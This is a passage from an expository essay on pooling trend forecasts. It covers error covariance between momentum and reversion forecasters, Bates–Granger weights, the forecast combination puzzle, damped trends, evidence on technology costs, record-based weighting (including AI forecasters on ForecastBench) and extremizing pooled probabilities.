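Suppose p is 0.5 and there are four years, two booms (G = 2) and two slumps (G = −2), with one good surprise and one equally large bad one in each pair. If the surprises are +0.5 and −0.5, the momentum errors are 0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and the reversion errors are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two errors multiply to −0.75 in every year, so the covariance is −0.75. If the surprises are +2 and −2, the momentum errors are −1, 3, −3 and 1, the reversion errors are −3, 1, −1 and 3, and the covariance is +3. The two camps' forecasts are as far apart as before, but their errors now have the same sign in every year.

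Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the covariance can be negative only if the typical shock is less than half the typical size of G. Ordinary growth can't meet this condition if the same share of the excess carries over every year. This year's excess is then p times last year's plus a shock, so var(G) = p² var(G) + var(e), which gives var(G) = var(e)/(1 − p²). The covariance is then var(e)/(1 + p), which is always positive. The correlation between the camps' errors is √((1 − p)/2), or 0.5 when p is 0.5.

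This may partly explain why *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) describes negatively related errors as ideal but rare in practice. Finding them requires looking at years when G was unusually large for that measure. People often convene a panel because G is unusually large, so averaging may work better that year than the long record suggests.

Averaging can still help when the covariance is positive. The common shock adds the same amount, var(e), to the expected squared error of both camps and their average, so it doesn't affect which does best. Without the shock, the error is (1 − p)G for momentum, pG for reversion and (½ − p)G for the average. The average therefore has the smallest error if p is between 0.25 and 0.75 or, when p varies from year to year, if its mean is in that range. Pritchett and Summers found a p of about 0.3 for national growth, at which an equal average narrowly beats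 reversion. At 0.2, reversion beats the equal average, and a different weight would do better than either.

### Whether mixed panels do better in practice

Batchelor and Dua (1995), in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, studied 22 American economists who forecast output, inflation, corporate profits and unemployment 6, 12 and 18 months ahead. Armstrong reports that averaging two of the economists' forecasts cut the mean squared error by 9.2%, and averaging ten cut it by 16.4%.

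Those gains are small. If the economists' errors had been independent, averaging two forecasts would have cut the squared error by 50% and averaging ten by 90%. When forecasters share a fraction r of their squared error, averaging n of them removes (1 − r)(1 − 1/n) of it. The figures for two and ten economists both imply that r was about 0.82. By this calculation, averaging would have cut the squared error by at most about 18%, however many similar economists were included.

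Batchelor and Dua sorted economists by the theory they said they used (43% were Keynesians, 20% monetarists and 12% supply-siders) and by their method, such as judgement or an econometric model. Averaging forecasts across different theories improved accuracy more than averaging within one theory. Mixing methods also helped, though less, perhaps because many of the economists used more than one. This suggests sorting trend forecasters by what they assume about persistence, since a spreadsheet and a gut feeling can both assume that a trend will continue. The evidence is indirect, however, because none of the study's categories separates forecasters who expect trends to continue from those who don't.

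Another study that Armstrong describes, by Lobo and Nair, comes closer. They forecast quarterly earnings for 96 companies with two sets of analysts' forecasts and two statistical extrapolations. Combining the two sets of analysts' forecasts cut the percentage error by 0.6% compared with the average error of the individual forecasts. Combining the two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and combining one of each cut it by 5.2%. The analysts knew things that weren't in the past figures, so some of that last gain probably came from extra information rather than a different view of trends.

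Averaging also gives modest gains in larger samples. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) covers 15,455 sets of forecasts from a long-running survey of professional economists. The mean forecast was off by 20% on average, compared with about 22% for a forecaster picked at random and 15% for the best forecaster in each set. The mean beat most forecasters in 67% of sets and all of them in 1.5%. A typical survey had about 35 forecasters, so if their errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging would have cancelled far more of the error.

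Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that cancelling errors can't be the general explanation for the accuracy of crowds, partly because lopsided sets of forecasts were no less accurate than symmetrical ones (the correlation was 0.03). This test doesn't settle the matter, because it measures lopsidedness around the forecasters' average, not around the outcome. Forecasts of one and three are symmetrical whatever the outcome, but their errors partly cancel if the outcome is 2.4 and not if it is 3.5.

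There is a stronger theoretical case for mixing. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compares the expected squared error of a crowd's weighted average with that of a member drawn at random, where the draw can favour skilled members. The crowd gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so the best person to add may be a weaker forecaster who differs from the rest. Suppose a panel has one momentum forecaster, with a mean squared error of 1. Adding an equally good momentum forecaster, whose errors have a covariance of 0.9 with the first's, reduces the mean squared error of their average to (1 + 1 + 1.8)/4 = 0.95. Adding a reversion forecaster instead, with a worse error of 1.5 but a covariance of only 0.2, reduces it to (1 + 1.5 + 0.4)/4 = 0.725.

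A crowd can be wise in this sense and still be inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people given misleading information about sports bets made biased predictions. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still better than its members. The same is true of the average of two doublings when the outcome is 3.5.

Mixing camps can also help a majority vote, under a similar condition. Suppose the members of a large panel vote independently on whether growth will stay above two doublings. When a boom has a lasting cause, 90% of momentum forecasters and 40% of reversion forecasters vote correctly. When the cause was a one-off, the figures swap. A panel drawn from one camp will be wrong on nearly every boom of the kind where only 40% of its members vote correctly. In a half-and-half panel, 65% vote correctly on either kind, so the majority is nearly always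 right. But if the 40% were 5%, only 47.5% of the mixed panel would vote correctly, and the majority would usually be wrong on both kinds.

Other kinds of variety may add little. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes surveys and simulations in which small crowds beat individuals, but demographic diversity within the crowd mattered far less. Differences in motive may not help either. In the model Keppo describes in *Wisdom of Strategically Diverse Crowds*, some forecasters want to conform and others want to stand out, and under simple averaging a mixed crowd never beats a uniform one. Keppo's remedy is to identify the subgroups and weight them, and sorting a trend panel into camps allows the same weighting.

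*Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes creating opposite errors deliberately by anchoring half of a crowd on a small value. This makes individual answers worse, in the hope that diversity rises by more than the average squared error. The method is a poor fit for a panel that already contains both camps, because pushing them further apart widens the bracket but also moves the average unless the two pushes are equal.

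### The dispute over diversity and ability

Page's theorem states that the error of the average forecast equals the average error minus diversity. More diversity doesn't necessarily reduce that error, because changing a forecast changes both terms. If the momentum forecaster predicts five doublings instead of three, diversity rises from 1 to 4, but the average forecast also moves from two to three. If the outcome is 2.4, the squared error of the average forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.36.

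Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses Page himself of this mistake. In a lecture Romaniega quotes, Page said that a large crowd error requires small diversity, and blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. Under the theorem, a large crowd error requires only that the average squared error be much larger than the diversity, and both can be large. In Romaniega's example, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 while the crowd's squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.1056. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets the point right in *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page warns against choosing the most diverse group because its average error must be high too.

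Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction Diversity and Selective Attention in the Wisdom of Crowds*, made a related slip. They found no significant correlation between diversity and crowd error in three guessing experiments, and described this as disagreeing with the theorem. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so no data can contradict it. Their experiments do count against the belief that diversity by itself lowers error, as Fontanari's later paper with Siqueira Neto makes clear.

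Romaniega is right that accuracy and diversity are not interchangeable. The crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts, so making those forecasts accurate enough guarantees an accurate crowd, while no increase in diversity does.

Most of Romaniega's paper concerns a different theorem, about problem solving, which Page published with Lu Hong in 2004. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability". In Romaniega's small example of how it works, there are four possible answers, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One solver can move from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1, but gets stuck at 0.5. Another can only move from 0.5 to 0.75. If each starts equally often from every answer, the first solver is more able, ending with 0.75 on average against 0.69 for the second. Copies of the more able solver do no better than one of them, but the two different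 solvers taking turns always reach the best answer.

Romaniega objects that the conclusion is almost built into the assumptions. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that every imperfect answer can be improved by someone in the pool, and that even the best solver sometimes fails. He instead lets one member of the diverse group make one answer worse, so that the group can stall in disagreement, and proves that a more able and less diverse group then does better. But his able group also succeeds by assumption, since none of its members ever makes an answer worse and one of them can always improve an imperfect one. Together, the two theorems mostly show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

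The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the 2004 theorem in 2014, and Kuehn and Singer published replies. Romaniega presents his paper as a response to such replies, which he says dealt particularly with the computer simulations.

Hong and Page and Romaniega's version both assume that all the solvers rank the answers in the same way, so a group can recognise an improvement and keep it. For pooling trend forecasts, this shared assumption matters more than the ones they dispute, because forecasters can't recognise an improvement when it is proposed. When the momentum forecaster proposes raising the pooled figure from two doublings to 2.5, nobody can check whether that is an improvement until the year is over.

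## Choosing the weights

With no outcome to go by, the coordinator has to choose the weights from an estimate of persistence. Suppose the momentum camp, which forecasts long-run growth + G, gets a weight of w, and the reversion camp, which forecasts long-run growth alone, gets 1 − w. Their weighted average is

long-run growth + wG.

The combined forecast equals the expected outcome, long-run growth + pG, when w = p, so the best weight on the momentum camp is the persistence the coordinator expects. In the running example, someone who gives momentum a weight of 0.3 forecasts 1.6 doublings and has in effect guessed that p is 0.3, even if nobody on the panel has mentioned persistence.

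A coordinator who is unsure about p should use its average as the weight. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the best weight is 0.4. If p is 1.2, the weights are 1.2 on momentum and −0.2 on reversion, and the combined forecast is 3.4 doublings.

A wrong weight adds (w − p)²G² to the expected squared error, so small mistakes matter little. With G at 2 and p at 0.3, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.16 and a weight of 1 adds 1.96. A common shock with a typical size of one doubling adds 1 whatever the weight. The coordinator therefore needs only a rough estimate of p, but if nobody chooses the weight deliberately, the panel's weight can end up far from p.

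### What a headcount does

The plain mean of the whole panel also gives momentum a weight, equal to the share of forecasters who follow that rule. The median gives it a weight too, usually 0 or 1. Here are five panels of 40 people in which every reversion forecaster predicts one doubling and every momentum forecaster predicts three.

| Reversion forecasters | Momentum forecasters | Mean | Median |
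|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 21 | 19 | 1.95 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 21 | 2.05 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 2.5 | 3 |

With 30 reversion and 10 momentum forecasters, the mean is the best forecast only if p is 0.25, and the median only if p is 0. In the middle of the table, if two people change their minds, the median moves by two doublings and the mean by 0.1. People often choose the median because a few wild answers barely affect it, but in a panel with two camps it leaves out the whole smaller camp. Trimming has the same effect, since dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the first panel removes all ten momentum forecasters and leaves a forecast of one doubling. Real panels also contain people who predict something in between, so their medians jump less.

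The headcount would be good evidence about p if each forecaster had separately studied whether the cause of the boom would last. More often it depends on whom the coordinator invited. A panel of the service's own engineers and a panel of economists could produce opposite majorities from the same record. Even a panel of ordinary people with no stake in the answer would probably lean towards momentum, since the participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment gave the latest figure too much weight at nearly every level of persistence.

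### One forecast per camp

The remedy is to average within each camp first, then combine the two averages with a weight of p on momentum. If p is 0.3, the combined forecast is 1.6 doublings whether the panel has 30 reversion forecasters and 10 momentum forecasters or the reverse. A larger camp still has some advantage, because averaging more members cancels more of their individual errors.

Weighting the camps depends on sorting people correctly. Suppose the coordinator wrongly puts five of the 30 reversion forecasters in the momentum camp. That camp's average falls from 3 doublings to 2.33, and at a weight of 0.5 the pooled forecast falls from 2 to 1.67. Giving a correctly sorted momentum camp a weight of 0.33 would produce the same forecast. A coordinator who doubts many of the labels can calculate what each rule implies from the record and compare it with the camp averages. If the momentum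 camp averages 2.33 when its rule gives 3, it probably contains some people who belong elsewhere. If a forecaster belongs to neither camp because she knows a specific fact, the coordinator should adjust the combined forecast for that fact.

Small camps are the other worry. If 39 people follow reversion and one follows momentum, pooling by camp with p at 0.5 gives half of the weight to one person, including any mistakes that are hers alone. But the plain mean gives her only a fortieth, which puts the forecast at 1.05 doublings when the expected outcome is 2. If everyone's private mistakes are about the same size, they would have to be nearly two doublings, about as large as G, before the plain mean became the better choice. A camp of three is safer. Clemen (1989) reports in *Combining forecasts*, a review of more than 200 works, that Libby and Blashfield (1978) found most of the gain from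 averaging came with the first two or three forecasts.

A better objection to weighting camps equally is that the coordinator decides how to divide forecasters into camps. Splitting the reversion camp into those who expect an immediate return to normal and those who expect it within two years would cut the momentum camp's weight from a half to a third. A weight based on an estimate of p doesn't change when someone redraws the camps.

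### The Bates–Granger formula

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a general formula for the best weights on two forecasts, using only the size of their past errors and the correlation between them. It assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average over the years. Call the standard deviations of the momentum and reversion errors σₘ and σᵣ, and their correlation ρ. The weight on momentum is then

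w = (σᵣ² − ρσₘσᵣ) / (σₘ² + σᵣ² − 2ρσₘσᵣ).

Suppose momentum's errors have a standard deviation of 2, reversion's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Then ρσₘσᵣ is −1, so the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2 and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Momentum's weight is 2/7, or about 0.29, although its typical error is twice as large as reversion's. The table shows how this weight changes with the correlation.

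| Correlation | Best weight on momentum | Error variance at best weight | Error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2/7 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −1/3 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Reversion alone has an error variance of 1, so equal weights beat it only in the first row. At a correlation of 0.5, momentum's error is reversion's error plus unrelated noise, so momentum adds nothing. A poor forecast can help a lot when its errors tend to offset those of the better one. In a teaching example from The Economics Network, one forecast has an error variance of 2 and the other has 12. The worse one still gets a weight of 0.25, and the combination has an error variance of 0.77.

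For these two camps, the formula gives w = p if p is the same every year. Both errors contain the same common shock, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving p × var(G) divided by var(G), which is p. The first row of the table therefore describes a measure with a persistence of 2/7, and the remaining 0.43 is the variance of the common shock, which no weighting can remove. The last row describes a measure whose growth tends to fall below normal after a boom. Unless the coordinator believes that about the measure in question, a negative weight on momentum more likely reflects a short or odd record.

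### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The formula needs the true standard deviations and correlation, but a coordinator has only estimates. According to Clemen, Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in the early nineteenth century but concluded that it was unusable because nobody knew how the errors were distributed. Newbold and Granger compared combining methods in 1974 and found that weights based on estimated correlations did badly. Winkler and Makridakis found the same in 1983 with series from the M-competition, a forecasting contest that ran many methods on 1,001 economic and demographic series. In the contest itself, a simple average beat the more elaborate combination that the organisers tried. James Stock and Mark Watson later named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle.

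Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. Their simulations and their reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies supported this. Suppose the coordinator of the two camps estimates p by regressing past growth on G. With n years of data, error in the estimate adds roughly var(e)/(n − 2) to the expected squared error, while equal weights add (0.5 − p)² × var(G). For ordinary growth with a p of 0.3, the estimated weight does better only after about 25 years. At a p of 0.4 it takes about 86 years, and at 0.1 about eight. Few panels have 25 comparable years to learn from. Estimating a separate weight for each of 40 forecasters is much harder, because ten years of records provide fewer outcomes than there are weights to estimate.

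Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore the correlation. In the example above, this means using the second row's weight of 1/5 everywhere. The error variance is then 0.48 instead of 0.43 when the true correlation is −0.5, and 1.12 instead of 1.00 when it is 0.5. Both are much better than equal weights, and the coordinator has one fewer number to estimate. This only works if the two standard deviations are about right.

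The coordinator can combine a measure's own record with the average for similar measures, weighting each by its precision. Suppose that p averages about 0.3 across similar measures, that individual measures typically differ from that average by about 0.2, and that ten years of the measure's own history give an estimate of 0.7. With ten years of ordinary growth, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3. The measure's own history then gets a weight of about 0.3, so the coordinator should use a p of about 0.4. That weight rises as the record gets longer.

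The record can also show whether the pooled forecast keeps erring in the same direction. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits Bates and Granger's example of two sets of monthly forecasts of airline passengers. The two sets had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had 150. Correcting each month's average by half of the previous month's error reduced that to 103. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a correction of about one half was a robust starting point and made combinations with estimated weights competitive again.

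A trend panel that corrects for half of its last miss would add half a doubling to this year's forecast if last year's was one doubling too low. The correction is sensible if the panel underestimated how long the cause of the growth would last, but it adds error if the miss came from a one-off event. Correcting by half helps only when the correlation between successive misses is above 0.25, which a coordinator can check much more easily on monthly data than on annual data.

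### Evidence on persistence from other series

If the measure's own history is too short, the estimate of p has to come from how other trends have behaved. The largest body of evidence concerns *damped trends*, forecasts in which growth shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) added a damping factor, φ, to a standard method that estimates a series' current level and trend. The forecast for the first step adds φ times the trend to the current level, the second step adds a further φ² times the trend, and so on. At φ = 1 the trend continues undiminished, and at φ = 0 the method forecasts no change.

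Across the 1,001 M-competition series, the average error over all horizons was 16.2% with damping allowed and 18.1% with a straight-line trend. The errors were almost the same one step ahead, at 8.3% and 8.7%, but 18 steps ahead they were 21.7% and 24.8%. This agrees with the house-price evidence that momentum is a better rule over one year than over five, and it suggests putting less weight on momentum for more distant target dates. It doesn't justify damping every trend heavily, because another system in the competition damped the trend in every series, and its errors were usually small but occasionally enormous.

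The damping factor φ differs from p because it shrinks all growth towards zero, while p shrinks only the excess. In the running example, a φ of 0.8 turns three doublings into 2.4, which corresponds to a p of 0.7. By the fifth year the same φ gives 0.98 doublings, slightly below the normal rate. If the measure has a well-established long-run rate, a coordinator who takes a damping factor from a forecasting package should apply it only to the excess.

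It is less clear how often yearly trends need damping. In the 1985 study, the fitted method damped the trend in only about 20% of the 20 yearly series. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) fitted the method to the 3,003 series of a later competition, and it damped the trend in 84% or 70% of them, depending on how the starting values were set. For the annual series alone, the figures in the paper's tables add up to 71% and 57%. The later sample deserves more trust because it is far larger, but the sensitivity to starting values shows how hard persistence is to measure on short series.

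Their 2009 paper also helps interpret the weight. In the model behind the method, the trend either continues or breaks at each step, and φ is the probability that it continues. A p of 0.3 can similarly be read as a 30% chance that the momentum camp is right and a 70% chance that the reversion camp is. This gives the same weighted average as assuming that 30% of the excess is certain to continue, but the likely outcomes are very different.

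#### Technology costs

The most direct evidence for technology comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). They collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount each year plus a random shock, and part of each shock carries into the following year. The carried share averaged 0.25 across the estimates for individual technologies, but it had to be 0.63 to match the size of the actual forecast errors.

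These shares imply that, on average, between 0.24 and 0.45 of one year's unusual progress carries over into the next year. In the model, none of it carries over into the year after that. So the evidence favours giving momentum a weight of roughly a quarter to just under a half when forecasting one year ahead, and little or no weight for later years.

Even the lower figure may exaggerate momentum, because many of the yearly costs are averages over the year. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk creates a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes. A coordinator who forecasts next year's average can use that correlation, but it disappears for forecasts of the cost on a particular day.

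Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved as they measured the trend over more years, up to 16, the longest window they report. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error τ years ahead, from a trend measured over m years, is the variance of one year's shock multiplied by τ + τ²/m. One year ahead, this multiplier is 1.25 for a 4-year window and 1.06 for a 16-year window. Ten years ahead, it is 35 for the 4-year window and 16.25 for the 16-year window. A forecaster who looks only at recent progress therefore loses a little accuracy next year and much more over a decade.

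The study has limits as evidence about p. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling, so the long-run rates of those they kept are probably more reliable than those of a technology picked in advance. There was also some evidence that actual progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

#### Energy experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) scored two sets of forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One set came from experts and the other from models that extrapolate past cost declines. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often. Their central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*,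 an account from CMCC, a research centre linked to the study. But for five of the six, both the experts and the models forecast costs that were too high, so no weighted average of the two would have been low enough.

The actual costs fell outside the range of the forecasts, so even giving all the weight to the better forecast would have left some error. The study attributes this to structural change across the sector, driven by policy and market forces, a common shock that lasted for years. The pessimism seems to have continued, since *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too high.

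Different models can also make similar errors. The generalized form of Moore's law forecasts costs from the passage of time, and Wright's law forecasts them from cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. A coordinator who treated their forecasts as independent evidence of continued progress would give them too much weight.

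Experts may be more useful for judging the cause of a trend than for forecasting its result. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much customising it needs, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on solar power and onshore wind, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. Similarly, a coordinator could ask the panel what caused a boom and take p from past booms with that kind of cause.

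### When unequal weights pay

In *Rule-Based Forecasting* (1992), Collopy and Armstrong tried to write down in advance when a forecaster should trust recent growth and when the long-run trend. They asked five forecasting experts to think aloud while forecasting real series, and turned the results into 99 rules for combining four simple methods. One method fits a line through the whole history, two follow the recent trend, and one forecasts no change. For short-range trends, the starting weights are 20% on the long-run line and 80% on the two recent-trend methods. The 80% corresponds to a lower p than it appears to, because these two methods smooth over several years, so their "recent trend" has already moved part of the way back to normal.

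The rules then adjust the weights for features of the series.

| If the series shows | The rules move |
|---|---|
| Six or more years of movement in the same direction | 10 points from the long-run line to the recent trend |
| An unusual last observation | 10 points from the recent trend to the long-run line |
| An unstable recent trend | 20 points from the recent trend to no change |
| A steady long-run trend, for distant forecasts | 15 points from the recent trend to the long-run line |

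On 90 annual series that had not been used to tune the rules, the rules' typical error was 13% lower than that of an equal-weights combination one year ahead, and 42% lower six years ahead. The advantage was largest where the series had a clear trend, little noise, a stable pattern and a known direction of pressure, such as a growing customer base. Where the direction was unknown, the rules and equal weights did about equally well. Equal weights were slightly better where a series showed two or more signs of instability. *Rule-Based Forecasting*, a later review by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, put the gain at one-third under ideal conditions and found neither gain nor harm elsewhere.

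Some of the 42% gain probably comes from including a long-run forecast at all, rather than from the weights. The equal-weights benchmark averaged five smoothing methods, none of which fitted a line through the whole history, so the rules also drew on a more varied set of methods. Consistent with this, averaging the five similar methods in the same study cut the error one year ahead by 22% compared with a typical one of them, but didn't help six years ahead, probably because by then they were all overshooting or undershooting together.

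Knowledge about causes seems to have mattered most. One series was General Motors' sales up to 1970, when a strike cost the company 20% of its annual sales. The rule for unusual last observations, which pulls the last figure back towards what the method would have predicted, had a large effect on that forecast. The strike produced a large negative G with a p near zero, and someone who knew about it could have set the weight without statistics. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) found that sorting series by the kind of pressure acting on them, such as growth, decay or a pull towards an average, improved the weights and the forecasts.

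Unequal weights are worth using when the coordinator has reason to think p is well away from 0.5, either because they know of a specific cause or because similar trends have a clear record. Otherwise, equal weights on the two camps are a reasonable default and add little error unless G is large.

### Weighting people by their record

Another way to set weights is to favour forecasters who have been accurate before. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring each person's contribution by comparing the crowd's score with and without them. Those who make the crowd worse get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to how much they help. In a 2015 paper covering more than 1,200 people forecasting current events, this method beat both the plain average and weights based on individual accuracy. In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed the simpler method of ranking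 people by recent accuracy and averaging the top five. They found that this "select crowd" did well across 90 existing data sets, including many where either the whole crowd or the single best person did poorly.

Both methods work when accuracy reflects skill that carries over to the next question. In a panel with two camps, accuracy also reflects which rule suited the period. Suppose the panel of 30 reversion and 10 momentum forecasters has a record from three boom years. Each year had a G of 2 and a lasting cause, and growth was 2.8 doublings. Momentum forecasters missed by 0.2 each time and reversion forecasters by 1.8, so the top five are all momentum forecasters. Budescu and Chen's method also keeps only momentum forecasters, because the crowd's average of 1.5 was too low and removing any reversion forecaster would have raised it. Both methods therefore give momentum a weight of 1.

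If the next boom has the same G but a p of 0.3, the expected outcome is 1.6 doublings, which is close to the whole panel's plain mean of 1.5 and well below the select crowd's prediction of three. The record covers 40 people over three years, but it may amount to a single observation about persistence, because one lasting cause produced all three booms.

If a record covers several separate booms, some of which lasted and some of which faded, the coordinator can still use it to estimate p for the camps, though the estimate will be as uncertain as any from a short record. Recent records are much safer for comparing forecasters within a camp. Members of the momentum camp all benefited equally from the long boom, so any difference in their accuracy comes from something else, such as better data or fewer mistakes. The coordinator can reasonably use individual records to weight people within each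 camp, and evidence about the cause of the growth to weight the camps against each other.

The best recent case for learned weights involves language models instead of people. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores predictions about real events once the outcomes are known. They formed 16 groups from 70 AI forecasters, where all members of a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they looked for pairs of weaker models that could match or beat the strongest one. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

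With weights learned from half of the questions, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% did so with learned weights and 6% with a simple average. Adding more models didn't help much, with 12 groups successful for three models and 11 for four or five.

These results are consistent with the combination puzzle, because Peng and colleagues had at least 500 scored questions to learn just two weights for each pair of models. A trend panel has perhaps ten years to learn from. The learned weights also didn't have to add up to one, so they could correct probabilities that were generally too high or too low as well as favour one model over the other.

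In practice, a coordinator could not expect to succeed as often as the reported 11 groups in 16. Peng and colleagues identified the strongest model and the eligible pairs from the same test questions they used for scoring, and they counted a group as a success if any of its pairs succeeded. The 28% is a better guide to how a pair picked in advance might do, though it still relies on knowing which models are weaker.

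They also divided the questions at random, so they learned and tested the weights on questions from the same period. Random division is a fair test of whether one model is generally better than another, but it can't show what happens when conditions change and the momentum rule's record from a long boom becomes misleading. To test for that, the coordinator should learn the weights from earlier questions and score them on later ones, preferably with a change of trend in between.

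## Whether to push pooled forecasts toward the extremes

Besides a central forecast, a planner may need a probability, such as the chance that the measure will more than quadruple next year. Any weighted average of the panel's probabilities lies between the lowest and the highest of them, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. In an example from Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), two doctors each judge a patient 90% likely to be healthy, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. Someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% sure, but every kind of average gives exactly 90%.

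*Extremizing* a pooled forecast means moving it further from the base rate than the plain average, and *anti-extremizing* means moving it closer. The main argument for extremizing is that forecasters have different evidence. Two camps that read the same growth chart have the same evidence but disagree about how to extrapolate it, so their pooled forecast usually needs little extremizing and sometimes needs anti-extremizing.

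### Why averages tend to be too cautious

One reason Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the right answer is 0.95, a forecaster can be too high by at most 0.05 but too low by as much as 0.95, so random errors pull the average towards the middle.

*Log odds* have no upper or lower limit. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, and 0.95 has log odds of 2.94. Suppose the correct probability is 0.95, and one forecaster is too high by 1.5 on the log odds scale while another is too low by 1.5. They report 0.99 and 0.81. Averaging those probabilities gives 0.90, but averaging their log odds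 gives 0.95. Baron and colleagues note that the median also avoids this problem.

The other reason to push pooled forecasts toward the extremes is that forecasters have separate evidence, and changing the scale or using the median doesn't help with this. A forecaster who knows she has seen only part of the evidence sensibly stays cautious. If ten people say 0.7, each for a different reason, the reasons together justify much more confidence than any one of them, but the average is still 0.7.

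The usual correction multiplies the average log odds by a factor, d:

log odds of the pooled forecast = d × average log odds of the panel.

A d of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a d above 1 pushes it away from 0.5, and a d below 1 pulls it toward 0.5.

| Forecasts | Log odds | Average | Pooled at d = 1 | Pooled at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.39 and 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
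| 0.8 and 0.3 | 1.39 and −0.85 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With two forecasters, a d of 2 adds their log odds, which is right if each has separate evidence and the base rate is 0.5. The forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 are both above 0.5, so the pooled forecast is higher than either. The forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3 mostly offset each other, so a d of 2 moves the pooled forecast by only six points.

### How much evidence the forecasters share

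*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a coin to illustrate the role of overlapping evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two people each see one flip land heads. Each should put the chance of a two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3, because there was only one piece of evidence. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The forecasts are identical either way, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

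Separate evidence doesn't always justify the full d of 2. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), uses a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip land heads and forecast tomorrow's flip. Each says 2/3, and someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4, which corresponds to a d of about 1.6. A d of 2 would give 4/5, which is too high because tomorrow's flip also depends on luck that can't be predicted from past flips. Growth forecasts are similar, since nobody on the panel has evidence about next year's common shock.

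The model in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* makes the role of overlap exact. The event depends on a large number of small signals, some favourable and some unfavourable, and it happens if their total is positive. Before anyone sees a signal, its probability is 0.5. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the signals, any two of them have a share λ of theirs in common, and each reports the correct probability given what she has seen. The model works on the *probit* scale, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and behaves much like log odds. The coordinator should multiply the average probit by

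γ × √((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

γ is roughly the number of separate forecasters the panel is worth. It equals N when nobody's evidence overlaps and 1 when everyone has seen the same things. Suppose two forecasters each use 30% of the signals and both say 0.75.

| Share of evidence in common | γ | Factor | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.65 | 0.96 |
| Half | 1.33 | 1.44 | 0.83 |
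| 90% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

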